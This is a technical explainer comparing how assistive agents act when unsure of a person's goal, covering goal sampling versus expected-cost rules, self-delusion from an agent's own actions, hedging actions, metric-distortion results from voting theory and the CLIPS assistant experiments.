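The assistant can still learn from the *effects* of what it does. The agent learns where the prize is when it opens the box. Similarly, if the assistant moves right and the person pulls the joystick sharply left, the pull is evidence about the person's goal, and how strong that evidence is depends on where the assistant was going.

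The mistake can be permanent. Suppose the assistant in the original example draws goal B and goes right. Someone with goal A would never go right, so the mistaken update reduces the probability of A to zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so the probability of A stays at zero whatever the person does afterwards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also explain the point without causal theory. The person has a joint plan in mind, but the assistant doesn't consult that plan when choosing its actions, so it shouldn't update its beliefs as if it did.

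The one exception is when the assistant's action can change the goal, because the action then does carry information about it. The fixed-goal assumption rules this out. For example, a diner who sees the fork heading for the carrots might settle for carrots. Ortega and colleagues use the boxes to make the general point that if opening a box determined where the prize was, the agent would be right to be certain of the prize's location.

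### Drawing once or drawing at every step

Even an assistant that handles its own actions correctly can behave very badly if it samples a new goal at every step. When the person does nothing informative, the posterior over goals doesn't change, so the assistant keeps switching between goals.

Suppose the assistant stands in the middle of a corridor, with one possible goal 10 steps to the left and another 10 steps to the right. Each goal has a probability of one-half, and these probabilities don't change until the assistant reaches an end. If it samples one goal and sticks to it, it reaches an end in 10 steps. If it samples again at every step, it follows a random walk and takes an average of 100 steps to reach an end.

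Redrawing takes 100 steps on average. Each random step of one unit in either direction raises the *square* of the distance from the start by an average of one, and the walk ends when this square reaches 10² = 100. In a corridor ten times as long, commitment would take 100 steps and redrawing would take an average of 10,000.

Both assistants reach the wrong end half the time and then have to walk 20 steps back. Counting that walk, the assistant that commits to one sampled goal takes 20 steps on average, and the one that redraws its goal at every step takes 110. They choose their first action with the same probabilities, which the policy mixture describes correctly. After that, the committed assistant keeps heading for the same end, while the other chooses each step independently of the last. The chance that the first ten steps all go left is therefore one-half for the committed assistant and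 1 in 1,024 for the other.

The expected-cost rule has no advantage in the corridor either. QMDP assumes that the assistant will learn the goal after its next step. Each step costs one unit, so going left and going right both have an expected cost of 11 at every point between the two ends, as does standing still if it also costs one unit. Whether the assistant ever reaches the goal depends only on how it breaks ties.

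Ortega and Braun give a harsher example of the same problem. In one environment, an agent gets a reward only if it takes action A k times in a row, and any B sends it back to the start. In the other, A and B are swapped. Trying one action k times is enough to identify the environment. An agent that resamples its policy at every step needs about 2^k steps to get such a run by chance. For k = 10, that is roughly 1,000 steps instead of 10. They suggest following the same sampled policy for several steps, but say even this can fail if the environment keeps changing.

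Most later work commits to the sampled policy. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, explain that an agent often has to follow one policy for a long time before it reaches anything informative or rewarding, and may never get there if it keeps switching. They recommend keeping the sampled policy until the end of a short task. For long tasks, or tasks with no clear end, they propose drawing again at intervals, because otherwise the agent would ignore what it has learned since the draw.

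An assistant that ignores new information can waste steps. Suppose that, in the corridor, it commits to the left, but the true goal is on the right, and the person makes this clear after three steps. The assistant takes 3 + 13 = 16 steps in total if it turns round at once, but 30 if it carries on to the left end first.

An assistant can keep its current goal until its beliefs change, instead of reconsidering it at a fixed interval. When new evidence changes the posterior from b to b′, an assistant pursuing goal g always keeps it if g has become more probable, and otherwise keeps it with probability b′(g)/b(g). If it gives up g, it draws a new goal from those that have become more probable, in proportion to how much probability each has gained.

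For example, suppose the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An assistant already pursuing A continues, while one pursuing B switches to A with probability 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The probability that the assistant is now pursuing A is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, as the goal-sampling rule requires. In the corridor, where the posterior doesn't change, this assistant never switches and arrives in 10 steps.

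Commitment also has a surprising connection with self-delusion. Imagine that the assistant in the corridor does treat its own actions as evidence. It steps left, becomes certain that the goal is on the left, and walks straight there. This isn't a coincidence. By the chain rule of probability, drawing each action from a mixture that the assistant updates on its own earlier actions gives

Σ_g b(g) × π_g(a₁|s₁) × π_g(a₂|s₂) × … ,

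and drawing one goal and following its policy throughout gives exactly the same probabilities. The "mistaken" update is thus a perfectly good record of which goal the assistant drew. It is a mistake only if the assistant takes it for a belief about what the *person* wants. An assistant that commits should store the goal it has drawn separately from the posterior, and update only the posterior when the person does something.

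### Systems trained to imitate

A system can end up with something like the goal-sampling rule without anyone choosing it. Suppose developers train a model on recordings of many experts who each knew their own goal, but the recordings don't include the goals. The usual training method makes the experts' actions as probable as possible under the model, which means minimising the average of −log π(a), where a is the action the expert took. This average is the part of the relative-entropy derivation that the assistant could affect, so the solution is the same. The ideal model outputs the policy mixture, weighted by how probable each goal is given the history so far.

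Sampling from the model's output then amounts to goal sampling, and always taking its top action amounts to voting. Neither method will produce the middle route in the example, because the recordings come from experts who know their goals and never take it. Training on these recordings builds in the premise that the assistant should copy informed behaviour.

Such a model is also prone to self-delusion. During training, every earlier action in the history came from an expert who knew the goal, so the model learns to treat earlier actions as evidence of the goal. During use, it treats its own actions the same way, even though it chose them without knowing the goal. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that keeps returning to its claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even though the customer has corrected it. They propose changing the training signal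 for the model's own actions, so that it learns from what an expert would have done in its place.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a similar signal in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and called it the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Each training example contained a record of attempts at a task, a current state, and the best action in that state for that task. The model had to predict the best action from the record and the current state.

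Many of the tasks were *bandits*, which are like slot machines with several levers that pay different average amounts. The goal corresponds to the hidden fact of which lever is best. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-lever bandits, with records of up to 500 pulls. When it played new bandits by sampling from its predictions, it did about as well as Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore. When it had to make a single choice from a fixed record, the researchers used voting, by taking its top prediction.

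In another test, DPT moved around a 10-by-10 room with a hidden target and earned a reward only while at the target. Given a record of random wandering that had earned an average of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. If the record included a visit to the target, DPT went straight there.

Lee and colleagues proved that an ideal DPT behaves exactly like Thompson sampling, and *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) then treated it as one of three cases in a more general theory. Two conditions in the proof correspond closely to the problems above. The first is that whoever produced the training records must have chosen their actions without inside knowledge of the task, so that the actions are not evidence about it. The second is that, in tasks with more than one step, the model's input must also include the actions it has already taken in the current attempt. These actions serve as a record of the goal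 it drew, so it keeps following that goal. The version in the main experiments omits them, so it draws a goal again at every step.

The proof also assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, and real models don't. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used bandit problems to test how far trained models depart from exact posterior sampling, based on two conditions that any exact sampler must meet.

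The first condition is that irrelevant details of the record must not affect the model's choices. In one test, the researchers sorted each record so that the lowest rewards came first. In another, they replaced the individual rewards from each lever with different ones that had the same average. Neither change should affect an exact sampler's choices, but both affected DPT's in every setting the researchers tried. A version of DPT designed to give the same output whatever the order of the record passed the sorting test but still failed the other one.

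The second condition is that an agent can't expect its own beliefs to drift in a known direction. If it now chooses lever 1 with probability 0.5, that probability must also average 0.5 across the futures it predicts. DPT can't predict rewards, so Chen and colleagues tested two variants that can. The first, DPT′, failed every time, but this result is hard to interpret because DPT′ learned to predict the reward of the best lever. When it simulates a future, it draws a lever and then predicts a reward as if that lever were the best one, which repeats the prize-and-frog mistake. Even an exact sampler could fail the test if it simulated futures this way. The other variant, GDPT, avoids this problem because it learned to predict the next pull and its reward from recordings of expert play, such as Thompson sampling. It still failed in all but two of the settings.

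These failures are less dramatic than they sound, because 5,000 samples per test are enough to detect even a small departure from the ideal, and a sorted record looks very unlike anything in training. On one type of bandit, GDPT's losses stayed close to those of Thompson sampling throughout. The mixture is therefore a reasonable first guess at how an imitation-trained model will act, but the model's action probabilities don't reliably indicate how likely it should consider each goal.

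## Actions that are good for several goals and best for none

In the example with L, R and M, the middle route is a *hedging action*, or hedge, because it is acceptable under both goals but best for neither. The expected-cost rule can select a hedge, but goal sampling never does if each goal's policy takes only the best actions for that goal.

### Why sampling can't have a lower expected Q-value

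Write Q̄(a) for Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s,a), the expected cost of action a. The goal-sampling rule takes action a with probability m(a), the policy mixture. The assistant's own draw is not evidence about the goal, so the expected Q-value of sampling is

Σ_a m(a) Q̄(a) ≥ the lowest Q̄(a) over all actions a.

The left side is a weighted average of the numbers Q̄(a), so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The expected-cost rule achieves that smallest number.

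The two sides are equal only if every action that sampling might produce has the lowest expected cost. This happens when one action is best for every goal that is still possible, or when those actions tie for the lowest expected cost, as in the corridor. Otherwise sampling is strictly worse. The proof doesn't depend on where the probabilities m(a) come from, so it also covers voting and the most-likely-goal rule.

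However, the inequality compares Q-values, which may not predict the assistant's actual cost because QMDP is optimistic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say the QMDP estimate is rarely tight for typical POMDPs.

This optimism especially affects hedges, since many of them are worthwhile only if the goal becomes clear later. Suppose that moving to the middle (M) costs 2 and leaves the assistant with the same choice as before, where the correct side costs 4 and the wrong side costs 20. The Q-value of M is then 2 + 4 = 6, as in the original table. But if the goals are equally likely and the assistant still doesn't know the goal when it reaches the middle, it has to guess, and M costs 2 + 12 = 14 on average. Sampling a goal at the start costs 12 on average, so sampling beats the expected-cost rule in this case. If the assistant has a probability q of learning the goal on the way to the middle, M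 costs 14 − 8q on average, which is better than guessing immediately only if q is above 25%.

A similar inequality holds for whole plans, without any assumption about Q-values. The expected cost of drawing one goal and following its policy to the end is the weighted average of the goal policies' true expected costs. At least one of those policies, followed every time, must do as well or better. So if the assistant's beliefs are right, randomness never lowers the expected cost. Sampling beats QMDP only when QMDP has chosen a bad plan, and some plan without randomness would do at least as well as sampling.

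### The cost of acting on the wrong goal

Sampling loses money, so to speak, each time the assistant draws one goal and the person wants another. Let a_g be the best action for goal g, and let

Δ_h(a) = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)

be the *excess cost* of action a when the true goal is h, compared with the best action for h. The expected cost of sampling is then

Σ_h b(h) V_h(s) + Σ_g Σ_h b(g) b(h) Δ_h(a_g).

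The first part is the cost that even an assistant that knew the goal would incur. The second part is the loss from sampling. Each of its terms multiplies the probability of drawing g when the person wants h by the excess cost of that mistake. A term is zero if g and h are the same goal, or if the same action is best for both.

The number of goals therefore matters less than how many different best actions they have. With 20 equally likely goals and an extra cost of D for every mistake, the expected loss is 0.95D if each goal has a different best action and zero if they all have the same one.

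With two goals, the loss is p(1 − p) × [Δ_A(R) + Δ_B(L)]. Both excess costs are 16 in the example, so the total expected cost of sampling is 4 + 32p(1 − p). M has an expected cost of 6, the lowest of any action when p is between 0.125 and 0.875. The table below gives the expected cost of each rule, assuming the Q-values are accurate.

| Probability of A | Expected-cost rule | Most-likely-goal rule | Goal-sampling rule |
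| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 (takes M) | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 6 (takes M) | 8.8 | 10.72 |
| 0.8 | 6 (takes M) | 7.2 | 9.12 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 (takes L) | 5.6 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 4.8 (takes L) | 4.8 | 5.52 |

At p = 0.9, M is no longer the best action, but it still has a lower expected cost than sampling. Sampling has the lower expected cost only when p exceeds about 0.933.

When p is above 0.5, the most-likely-goal rule loses 16(1 − p) and sampling loses 2p times as much. An assistant that is almost certain of the goal therefore loses almost twice as much by sampling as by following the more likely goal, though both losses are small.

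The most-likely-goal rule doesn't always beat sampling. It ignores how bad a mistake would be, while sampling sometimes avoids the worst one. Suppose L costs 200 instead of 20 when the goal is B. At p = 0.7, the most-likely-goal rule always chooses L, at an expected cost of 62.8. Sampling has an expected cost of 48.52, and M still costs 6.

A well-known philosophical example has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes it from a 1991 paper by Frank Jackson. A doctor is treating a patient's minor skin complaint and has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The encyclopedia gives a cure a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. B and C are equally likely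 to be the cure, so each has an expected value of 0, compared with 90 for A.

The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. A doctor who sampled would pick B or C with equal probability and never prescribe A. The example also counts against choosing whatever is most likely to be best, which is how voting works.

Hedges are common in ordinary movement. Javdani and colleagues show that their robot's help depends on where its hand is. When the hand is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot helps more as one object becomes the more likely goal. In another position, moving forward helps with both, so the robot can make progress even when the objects are equally likely goals.

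Whether the hand should move between the two objects or towards one of them depends on where they are. Suppose the person is equally likely to want either object, and cost is the distance travelled. If the objects are 4 units ahead, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 to the right, each is 5 units away. A step of one unit straight ahead leaves the hand 4.24 units from both, so the total distance is 0.24 units longer than the direct route to either object. A step towards one object adds nothing if it is the correct one and 0.82 units if it is not, an average of 0.41. If the objects are instead directly to the left and right, 3 units away, a step forward adds 1.16 units, which is more than the average of 1 unit added by a step towards one of them.

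An assistant can also hedge by choosing where to wait. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) uses the term *planning centroid* for a reachable state with the lowest weighted average cost to a set of possible goals. If the weights are the goal posterior, this is the best place for the assistant to be when it learns the goal. However, the definition leaves out the cost of getting there. Q-values include that cost, so an assistant that minimises expected cost won't travel a long way to reach a slightly better position.

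### When sampling costs at most twice as much

To see how much an assistant can lose by never hedging, suppose several rooms open off a hall, each 10 steps from it. The assistant has to leave a trolley somewhere before learning which room the person wants it in. The person then pushes it the rest of the way, and only the person's steps count.

If the assistant leaves the trolley in the hall, the person always pushes it 10 steps. If the assistant takes it to a room chosen at random, the person pushes it 0 steps if the guess was right and 20 if it was wrong. With two equally likely rooms, sampling averages 10 steps, the same as leaving the trolley in the hall. With 20 equally likely rooms, the average is 19, and it approaches 20 as the number of rooms increases.

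The same limit applies whenever excess costs behave like distances. This means that Δ_h(a) is the distance between a and a_h, that distances are the same in both directions, and that going via a third point is never shorter than going directly. The last condition is the *triangle inequality*. For any hedge x and any goals g and h, it gives

Δ_h(a_g) ≤ Δ_g(x) + Δ_h(x).

Multiplying both sides by b(g) b(h) and adding up over all pairs of goals gives

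loss from sampling ≤ Σ_g b(g) Δ_g(x) + Σ_h b(h) Δ_h(x) = 2 × the expected excess cost of x.

Pairs in which g and h are the same goal add nothing to the left side, so leaving them out of the right side gives a tighter limit. For n equally likely goals, the factor falls from 2 to 2 − 2/n. With two such goals it is 1, so no hedge can beat sampling.

But M beats sampling when A and B are equally likely, with an expected excess cost of 2 against 8. The excess costs in that example violate the triangle inequality, because mistaking one goal for the other has an excess cost of 16, while the excess costs of M under the two goals add up to only 4. The robot hand's excess costs violate it too, since 0.82 is more than 0.24 + 0.24. Excess costs may violate the inequality even when the cost of a movement is its length.

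When excess cost grows with the square of the distance from the best action, sampling a goal also has exactly twice the average excess cost of taking the weighted mean of the goals' best actions, whatever the probabilities. This follows because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Javdani and colleagues mention an earlier robot control system, by Hauser, that assumes squared-distance costs.

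Voting theorists have studied nearly the same problem. In *random dictatorship*, a randomly drawn voter's favourite candidate wins. This is goal sampling if voters stand for goals and candidates for actions. In *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich and Postl (2015) treat each voter's cost for a candidate as the distance between them. They prove that the expected total cost of random dictatorship is at most 3 − 2/n times the best candidate's total cost, where n is the number of voters.

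The limit here is 3 rather than 2 because voters may be some distance from even their favourite candidate. Suppose candidates X and W are 2 units apart, 99 voters stand exactly where X is, and one stands halfway between X and W but very slightly prefers W. The total cost is about 1 for X and 199 for W. Random dictatorship elects W one time in a hundred, which barely benefits that one voter and is much worse for the other 99. Its expected cost is therefore about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98.

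If every voter has the same position as their favourite candidate, Anshelevich and Postl's limit falls to 2 − 2w/n, where w is the smallest number of first-choice votes for any candidate who has at least one. This matches the limit for goals, because the best action for a goal has zero excess cost under that goal.

The guarantee is more impressive in voting than in assistance, because the voting rule uses only each voter's ranking of the candidates, not the distances. From rankings alone, no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised rule that guarantees 2.1248, close to the proven limit of 2.11264 for any rule. It also cites a proof that no rule that always elects some voter's first choice can improve on 3 in general. A rule that guarantees well below 3 must therefore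 sometimes elect a candidate who is nobody's first choice, which is the voting equivalent of a hedge.

An assistant with Q-values can calculate the expected cost of each action directly, so it gains nothing from this kind of guarantee. The guarantee is more useful to a designer who knows the best action for each goal but not the cost of a mistake, if there is reason to think the excess costs behave like distances.

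### Moves that can't be undone

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) explains that the lowest cost of getting from one state to another always satisfies the triangle inequality but, unlike a distance, may be different in the opposite direction.

Suppose the rooms in the trolley example are at the bottom of ramps, so that pushing the trolley down from the hall still costs 10 but pushing it back up costs 50. Leaving it in the hall still costs 10, while putting it in a wrong room now costs 60. With 20 rooms, sampling costs 57 on average, or 5.7 times as much as leaving the trolley in the hall. More generally, if undoing a move never costs more than k times as much as making it, the proof above gives a factor of 1 + k instead of 2. If moves can't be undone, k is unbounded, so there is no fixed limit on how much worse sampling can be.

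In the example with L, R and M, suppose that going the wrong way costs 2,000 instead of 20. When the goals are equally likely, sampling has an expected cost of 1,002, compared with 6 for M. Even at p = 0.99, sampling has an expected cost of 43.52. Sampling still chooses L and R with the same probabilities as before, but the expected-cost rule now takes M until the assistant is about 99.9% sure of the goal.

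Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' experiments include a similar case, in which unlocking one door can make another goal unreachable. To save computation, their assistant ignores goals with a probability below 2%. This is usually harmless, but an ignored goal may be the reason to hedge. In the example with a cost of 2,000, an assistant that ignored goal B at p = 0.99 would take L, raising the expected cost from 6 to 23.96.

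If a mistake makes the goal impossible to reach, the cost-to-go is infinite, and so is the expected cost of every action that risks the mistake, however unlikely it is. If every available action rules out some goal, they all have infinite expected cost, and minimising expected cost doesn't distinguish between them. A designer has to put a finite cost on failure, for example by ending the task at a deadline, and the size of that cost determines how much the assistant hedges. This is a small version of a wider worry, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that expected utility can give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes.

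### Risk and the worst case

A hedge can be a mediocre compromise. If M cost 11 instead of 6, the expected-cost rule would still take it at p = 0.5, since L and R cost 12 on average. The person would then get slow help every time and never the quick help that costs 4. The rule does limit how bad the compromise can be. At a cost of 11, it takes M only when p is between about 0.44 and 0.56, and it would never take M at a cost above 12. Anyone who still objects to M is objecting to judging actions by their average cost.

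Some people would prefer the gamble, and others would accept a higher expected cost to avoid it. Expected utility theory can accommodate both because, as the encyclopedia points out, an outcome that is twice as good needn't have twice the utility. For example, a cautious designer could minimise the expected *square* of the total cost, which makes a cost of 20 count 25 times as much as a cost of 4. With the original costs, the assistant would then take M until p reached about 0.95. Sampling would still have no advantage, since its expected squared cost is also an average over actions. But the known-goal problems would become harder to solve, because the square of a total isn't the sum of the squares of the steps, so the assistant would have to keep track of its total cost so far.

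A more extreme approach is to ignore the probabilities and choose the action with the lowest worst-case cost. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that this can make a robot that is unsure what reward to pursue far too cautious, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They instead optimise a weighted combination of the average result and the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The designer sets the weight according to how dangerous the task is.

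These approaches can differ a lot even when they all recommend the same hedge at p = 0.5:

| What the assistant minimises | Probability of A at which it switches from M to L |
| --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 0.875 |
| Expected squared cost | 0.948 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.994 |
| Worst-case cost | 1 |

Worst-case reasoning can also lead away from a hedge. Suppose goal B is a much longer job, which adds 26 to the cost of every action under that goal. The worst-case cost is now 46 for L, 30 for R and 32 for M, so the assistant takes R, although this costs 16 more than necessary if the goal is A. The expected-cost rule is unaffected, because the extra 26 raises the average cost of every action by the same amount. Minimising the worst-case excess cost also avoids the problem, since this is still 16 for L and R and 2 for M. Brown and colleagues offer a related version of their method that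 measures performance relative to the person who gave the demonstrations.

Randomising can help an assistant that cares about the worst case. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Blanchet and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a player wins or loses a fixed amount depending on whether their choice matches an opponent's. Either fixed choice can lose every time, but a player who tosses a coin breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. In the original example without M, L and R each have a worst-case cost of 20, while a fair coin toss between them has an expected cost of 12 under either goal.

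When one action is good for several goals, someone who chooses by the worst case may have little need to randomise. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues apply their method to choosing where to test a policy that a government may later adopt at several other sites. When one test site is the closest match to all of those sites, their solution assigns it a probability of almost one.

In the example without M, the fair coin's probabilities depend on the costs, not on the assistant's beliefs. Goal sampling uses the posterior probabilities instead. At p = 0.9, an assistant that samples goals goes left 90% of the time, so its expected cost if the goal is B is 18.4, compared with the 12 that the coin guarantees.

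## Experiments that compare the rules

In the worked examples, the Q-values and goal probabilities are given. A working assistant has to estimate both, and its estimates will be partly wrong. It may also spend most of its time in situations where the goal policies agree, so both rules choose the same action. How much an assistant loses by sampling a goal therefore depends a lot on the task.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996) treated robot navigation as a POMDP and compared various heuristics for choosing actions, both in simulation and on a real robot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the expected-cost rule with goal sampling for an assistant that is unsure of a person's goal.

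### The CLIPS assistant

The assistant, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), observes a person's actions, receives an instruction, infers what the person is probably trying to do, and then helps. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both their own actions and the assistant's. For each possible goal it computes a nearly optimal joint plan, then calculates how likely the person's actions and words would be under that plan.

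To process the person's words, CLIPS simulates the joint plan and selects the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key. It assumes that the person mentions a random subset of these, with a maximum of three or four depending on the task. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to express each possible subset with the sentence they used. This lets CLIPS interpret vague or incomplete requests. In one puzzle, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

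The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles and 25 household tasks. In the puzzles, the person wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. A key opens a door of its own colour and disappears after one use. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors, but it can't pick up gems. In the household tasks, the person is preparing food, setting a table or getting drinks, and there are 6 or 12 possible goals. The table-setting goals, for example, differ in the number of places and in whether the person also wants cutlery or bowls.

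All the goals start out equally likely. Many of the instructions are ambiguous, and in some problems the person's actions and words together don't settle the goal. Given all the evidence, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74 in the puzzles and 0.63 in the household tasks. This left plenty of uncertainty, which the two rules handle differently.

In the main comparison, the assistant stopped updating its posterior after the person's instruction (or the last one, in the household tasks with several). It then helped a simulated person who followed a joint plan for the true goal. If the assistant's behaviour became ten times more likely to come from random choices than from a plan for that goal, the simulated person began working alone. In most problems, this limited the damage a wrong guess could do.

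### Sampling against expected cost

Both rules used the same beliefs. The sampling assistant drew one goal and followed the policy for that goal to the end. In the puzzles, CLIPS also assigned probabilities to four cost functions for how much the person minded each kind of work. The sampling assistant drew one of these along with the goal, so it could choose an unsuitable door even when it had drawn the right gem.

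Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how well each assistant chose keys to fetch, doors to open or household items to collect. *Precision* is the share of its choices that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct choices that it made. They also measured the length of the whole plan and the cost of the person's own actions, both relative to the expected-cost rule. Standard errors are in brackets.

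| Measure | Puzzles, expected cost | Puzzles, sampling | Household, expected cost | Household, sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.03) | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.06) |
| Recall | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.65 (0.06) |
| Plan length | 1 | 1.09 (0.04) | 1 | 1.22 (0.06) |
| Human cost | 1 | 1.08 (0.02) | 1 | 1.33 (0.07) |

Sampling did worse on every measure. In the puzzles the gap was small, and the difference in precision could easily be chance. The difference in human cost is less likely to be chance, at four standard errors. In the household tasks, sampling raised the person's costs by a third, a difference of nearly five standard errors.

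These standard errors reflect only the variation among the problems the researchers wrote. The researchers made many of the problems ambiguous on purpose, so the differences between the rules would presumably be smaller for an assistant that handles mostly clear requests.

One likely reason the gap is so much larger in the household tasks is that many of the household goals contain one another. Suppose a person setting the table is equally likely to want two, three or four forks. If the sampling assistant draws "two", it brings two forks and stops, although there is a two-thirds chance that the person needs more. The expected-cost rule accounts for all three goals, which favours fetching a third fork. The results fit this explanation. The expected-cost assistant collected everything the person needed in every task, along with a few extra items, while the sampling assistant missed about a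 third of what the person needed.

### Two red doors

One puzzle clearly shows the value of hedging. The person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS infers that the person probably wants either the blue gem or the green gem, with blue more likely. Opening door 2 is part of the most efficient plan for the blue gem but leaves the green gem out of reach, while door 3 leads to both gems.

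The expected-cost rule opens door 3. Sampling opens door 2 in 66% of cases, because keeping the green gem reachable has no benefit for a policy designed only for the blue one.

If sampling opens door 2 exactly when it draws the blue gem, the posterior probability of blue is about 0.66. If that probability is accurate, the person wants the green gem 34% of the time, and sampling cuts off the gem they want in 0.66 × 0.34, or about 22%, of cases. The most-likely-goal rule would always open door 2, so it would cut off the gem they want in 34% of cases, while the expected-cost rule never cuts it off.

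In another puzzle, sampling worked better. The person pursued their true goal inefficiently, and CLIPS inferred the wrong one. The expected-cost assistant then confidently did the wrong thing, while the sampling assistant sometimes helped when it drew a goal to which CLIPS had assigned a lower probability.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report only one failure of this kind in the 30 puzzles. The expected-cost rule would average 0.97 with a standard error of 0.03, as in the table, if it scored perfectly on 29 puzzles and zero on the other. The sampling assistant's average of 0.91 includes whatever it gained from this puzzle, so it must have lost more than that on the others. One failure is far too few to estimate how often randomness would let an assistant succeed despite wrong beliefs.

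### With less evidence about the goal

The researchers also tested both rules with an assistant that used only the person's actions or only the instruction. Here is the average human cost in each case, again relative to the expected-cost rule with both kinds of evidence.

| Evidence used | Puzzles, expected cost | Puzzles, sampling | Household, expected cost | Household, sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
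| Actions and instruction | 1 | 1.08 (0.02) | 1 | 1.33 (0.07) |
| Instruction only | 1.18 (0.07) | 1.19 (0.04) | 1.35 (0.08) | 1.48 (0.09) |
| Actions only | 1.46 (0.08) | 1.45 (0.05) | 1.33 (0.07) | 1.77 (0.16) |

In the puzzles, the evidence the assistant used mattered more than the rule it followed. Ignoring the instruction raised the person's costs by 46%, while switching to sampling raised them by 8%. A sampling assistant that used all the evidence did better than an expected-cost assistant that used only part of it. In the household tasks, however, switching to sampling raised costs as much as ignoring the instruction did.

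The action-only results in the puzzles are the most favourable to sampling. Its precision was 0.72 (standard error 0.04), compared with 0.43 (0.09) for the expected-cost rule. Recall (0.41 for sampling against 0.40) and human cost were almost the same for both rules. Sampling's plans were slightly shorter, at 1.58 (0.12) against 1.68 (0.15), but that difference could easily be chance.

The way precision treats random choices may partly explain how an assistant can be so much more precise without being more helpful. Suppose an assistant fetches the right key in 40% of runs and nothing in the others, because the other goals it might draw require no key. Everything it fetches is correct, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.4. An assistant that doesn't randomise makes the same choice in every run, so if only one key is useful and it fetches a single key, it scores either 1 or 0 on both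 measures. The expected-cost rule's results look roughly like this, since its precision and recall are close together and scores of 1 or 0 on 30 puzzles would give a standard error of about 0.09.

In these puzzles, both rules also had to choose actions using very little information about the goal. Using the person's actions alone, the assistant gave the true gem an average probability of 0.31, barely above the 0.25 it would give if it treated all four gems as equally likely.

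Sampling had no such advantage in the household tasks. With action-only inference, its precision was 0.46 (0.06), against 0.61 (0.07) for the expected-cost rule, and its recall was 0.45 (0.05) against 0.84 (0.07). Its plans were also longer, at 1.61 (0.14) against 1.30 (0.07). If the nesting of goals explains the earlier result, it would explain this one too, because an assistant that is unsure how many places to set can still usefully bring plates.

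With the instruction alone, sampling had lower precision in both the puzzles (0.79 against 0.90) and the household tasks (0.45 against 0.59). The lower precision made almost no difference to the person's costs in the puzzles.

For comparison, the researchers tested assistants that followed the instruction literally, without considering the person's goal. These raised the person's costs by 52% to 58% in the puzzles and 54% in the household tasks. The sampling assistant with full evidence did much better. The researchers also tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on the puzzles. Its precision was only 0.39, but it often misread where the keys and doors were, so its score is weak evidence of how it would decide under uncertainty.

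### Letting the beliefs change

Freezing the posterior simplifies the comparison but deprives the assistant of useful evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reran the expected-cost rule while updating the posterior as the simulated person continued to act.

The extra evidence helped the action-only assistant far more than switching to sampling did. In the puzzles, its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88, relative plan length fell from 1.68 to 1.15, and relative human cost fell from 1.46 to 1.09. In the household tasks, relative human cost fell from 1.33 to 1.04.

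The assistant that used both kinds of evidence had less room to improve. In the puzzles, its precision and recall rose from 0.97 to 1.00, so it made the right choices even in the puzzle where the original inference had failed. Sampling had helped only some of the time in that puzzle.

Updating caused a problem in one household task, where the assistant and the simulated person got into a *livelock*, each reacting to the other without making progress. This case raised the average human cost in the household tasks to 1.13 times its earlier level, with a standard error of 0.17. Apart from this case, updating made the assistant slightly more helpful on average.

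The comparison has an important gap because the researchers didn't test a sampling assistant that could change its goal. Theirs drew a goal once and kept it, however clearly the person's later actions indicated a different one. An assistant that reconsidered its goal when the evidence changed would probably have performed somewhat better, but reconsidering wouldn't help after it had opened the wrong red door.

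### Agreement with human judgement

A hundred people in the United States also judged the puzzles. Each participant watched the person's actions in 15 puzzles, read the instructions, and then chose which keys the assistant should fetch or which doors it should open. This gave 50 judgements for each puzzle. The participants' average precision was 0.83 and their average recall was 0.85, so with full evidence both rules performed better than the average participant.

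The two rules also matched the participants' average judgements equally well, with a correlation of 0.96. But averaging over many people favours the sampling rule, so this result doesn't show that the rules are equally good models of how people would help. Suppose 33 of 50 participants would open a certain door. The average judgement is then 0.66, which a sampling assistant matches perfectly if it opens the door 66% of the time, even if every participant is certain of their own answer. If an assistant always opens the door, its value is 1, so it appears to agree less with the participants, although it does what most of them would do.

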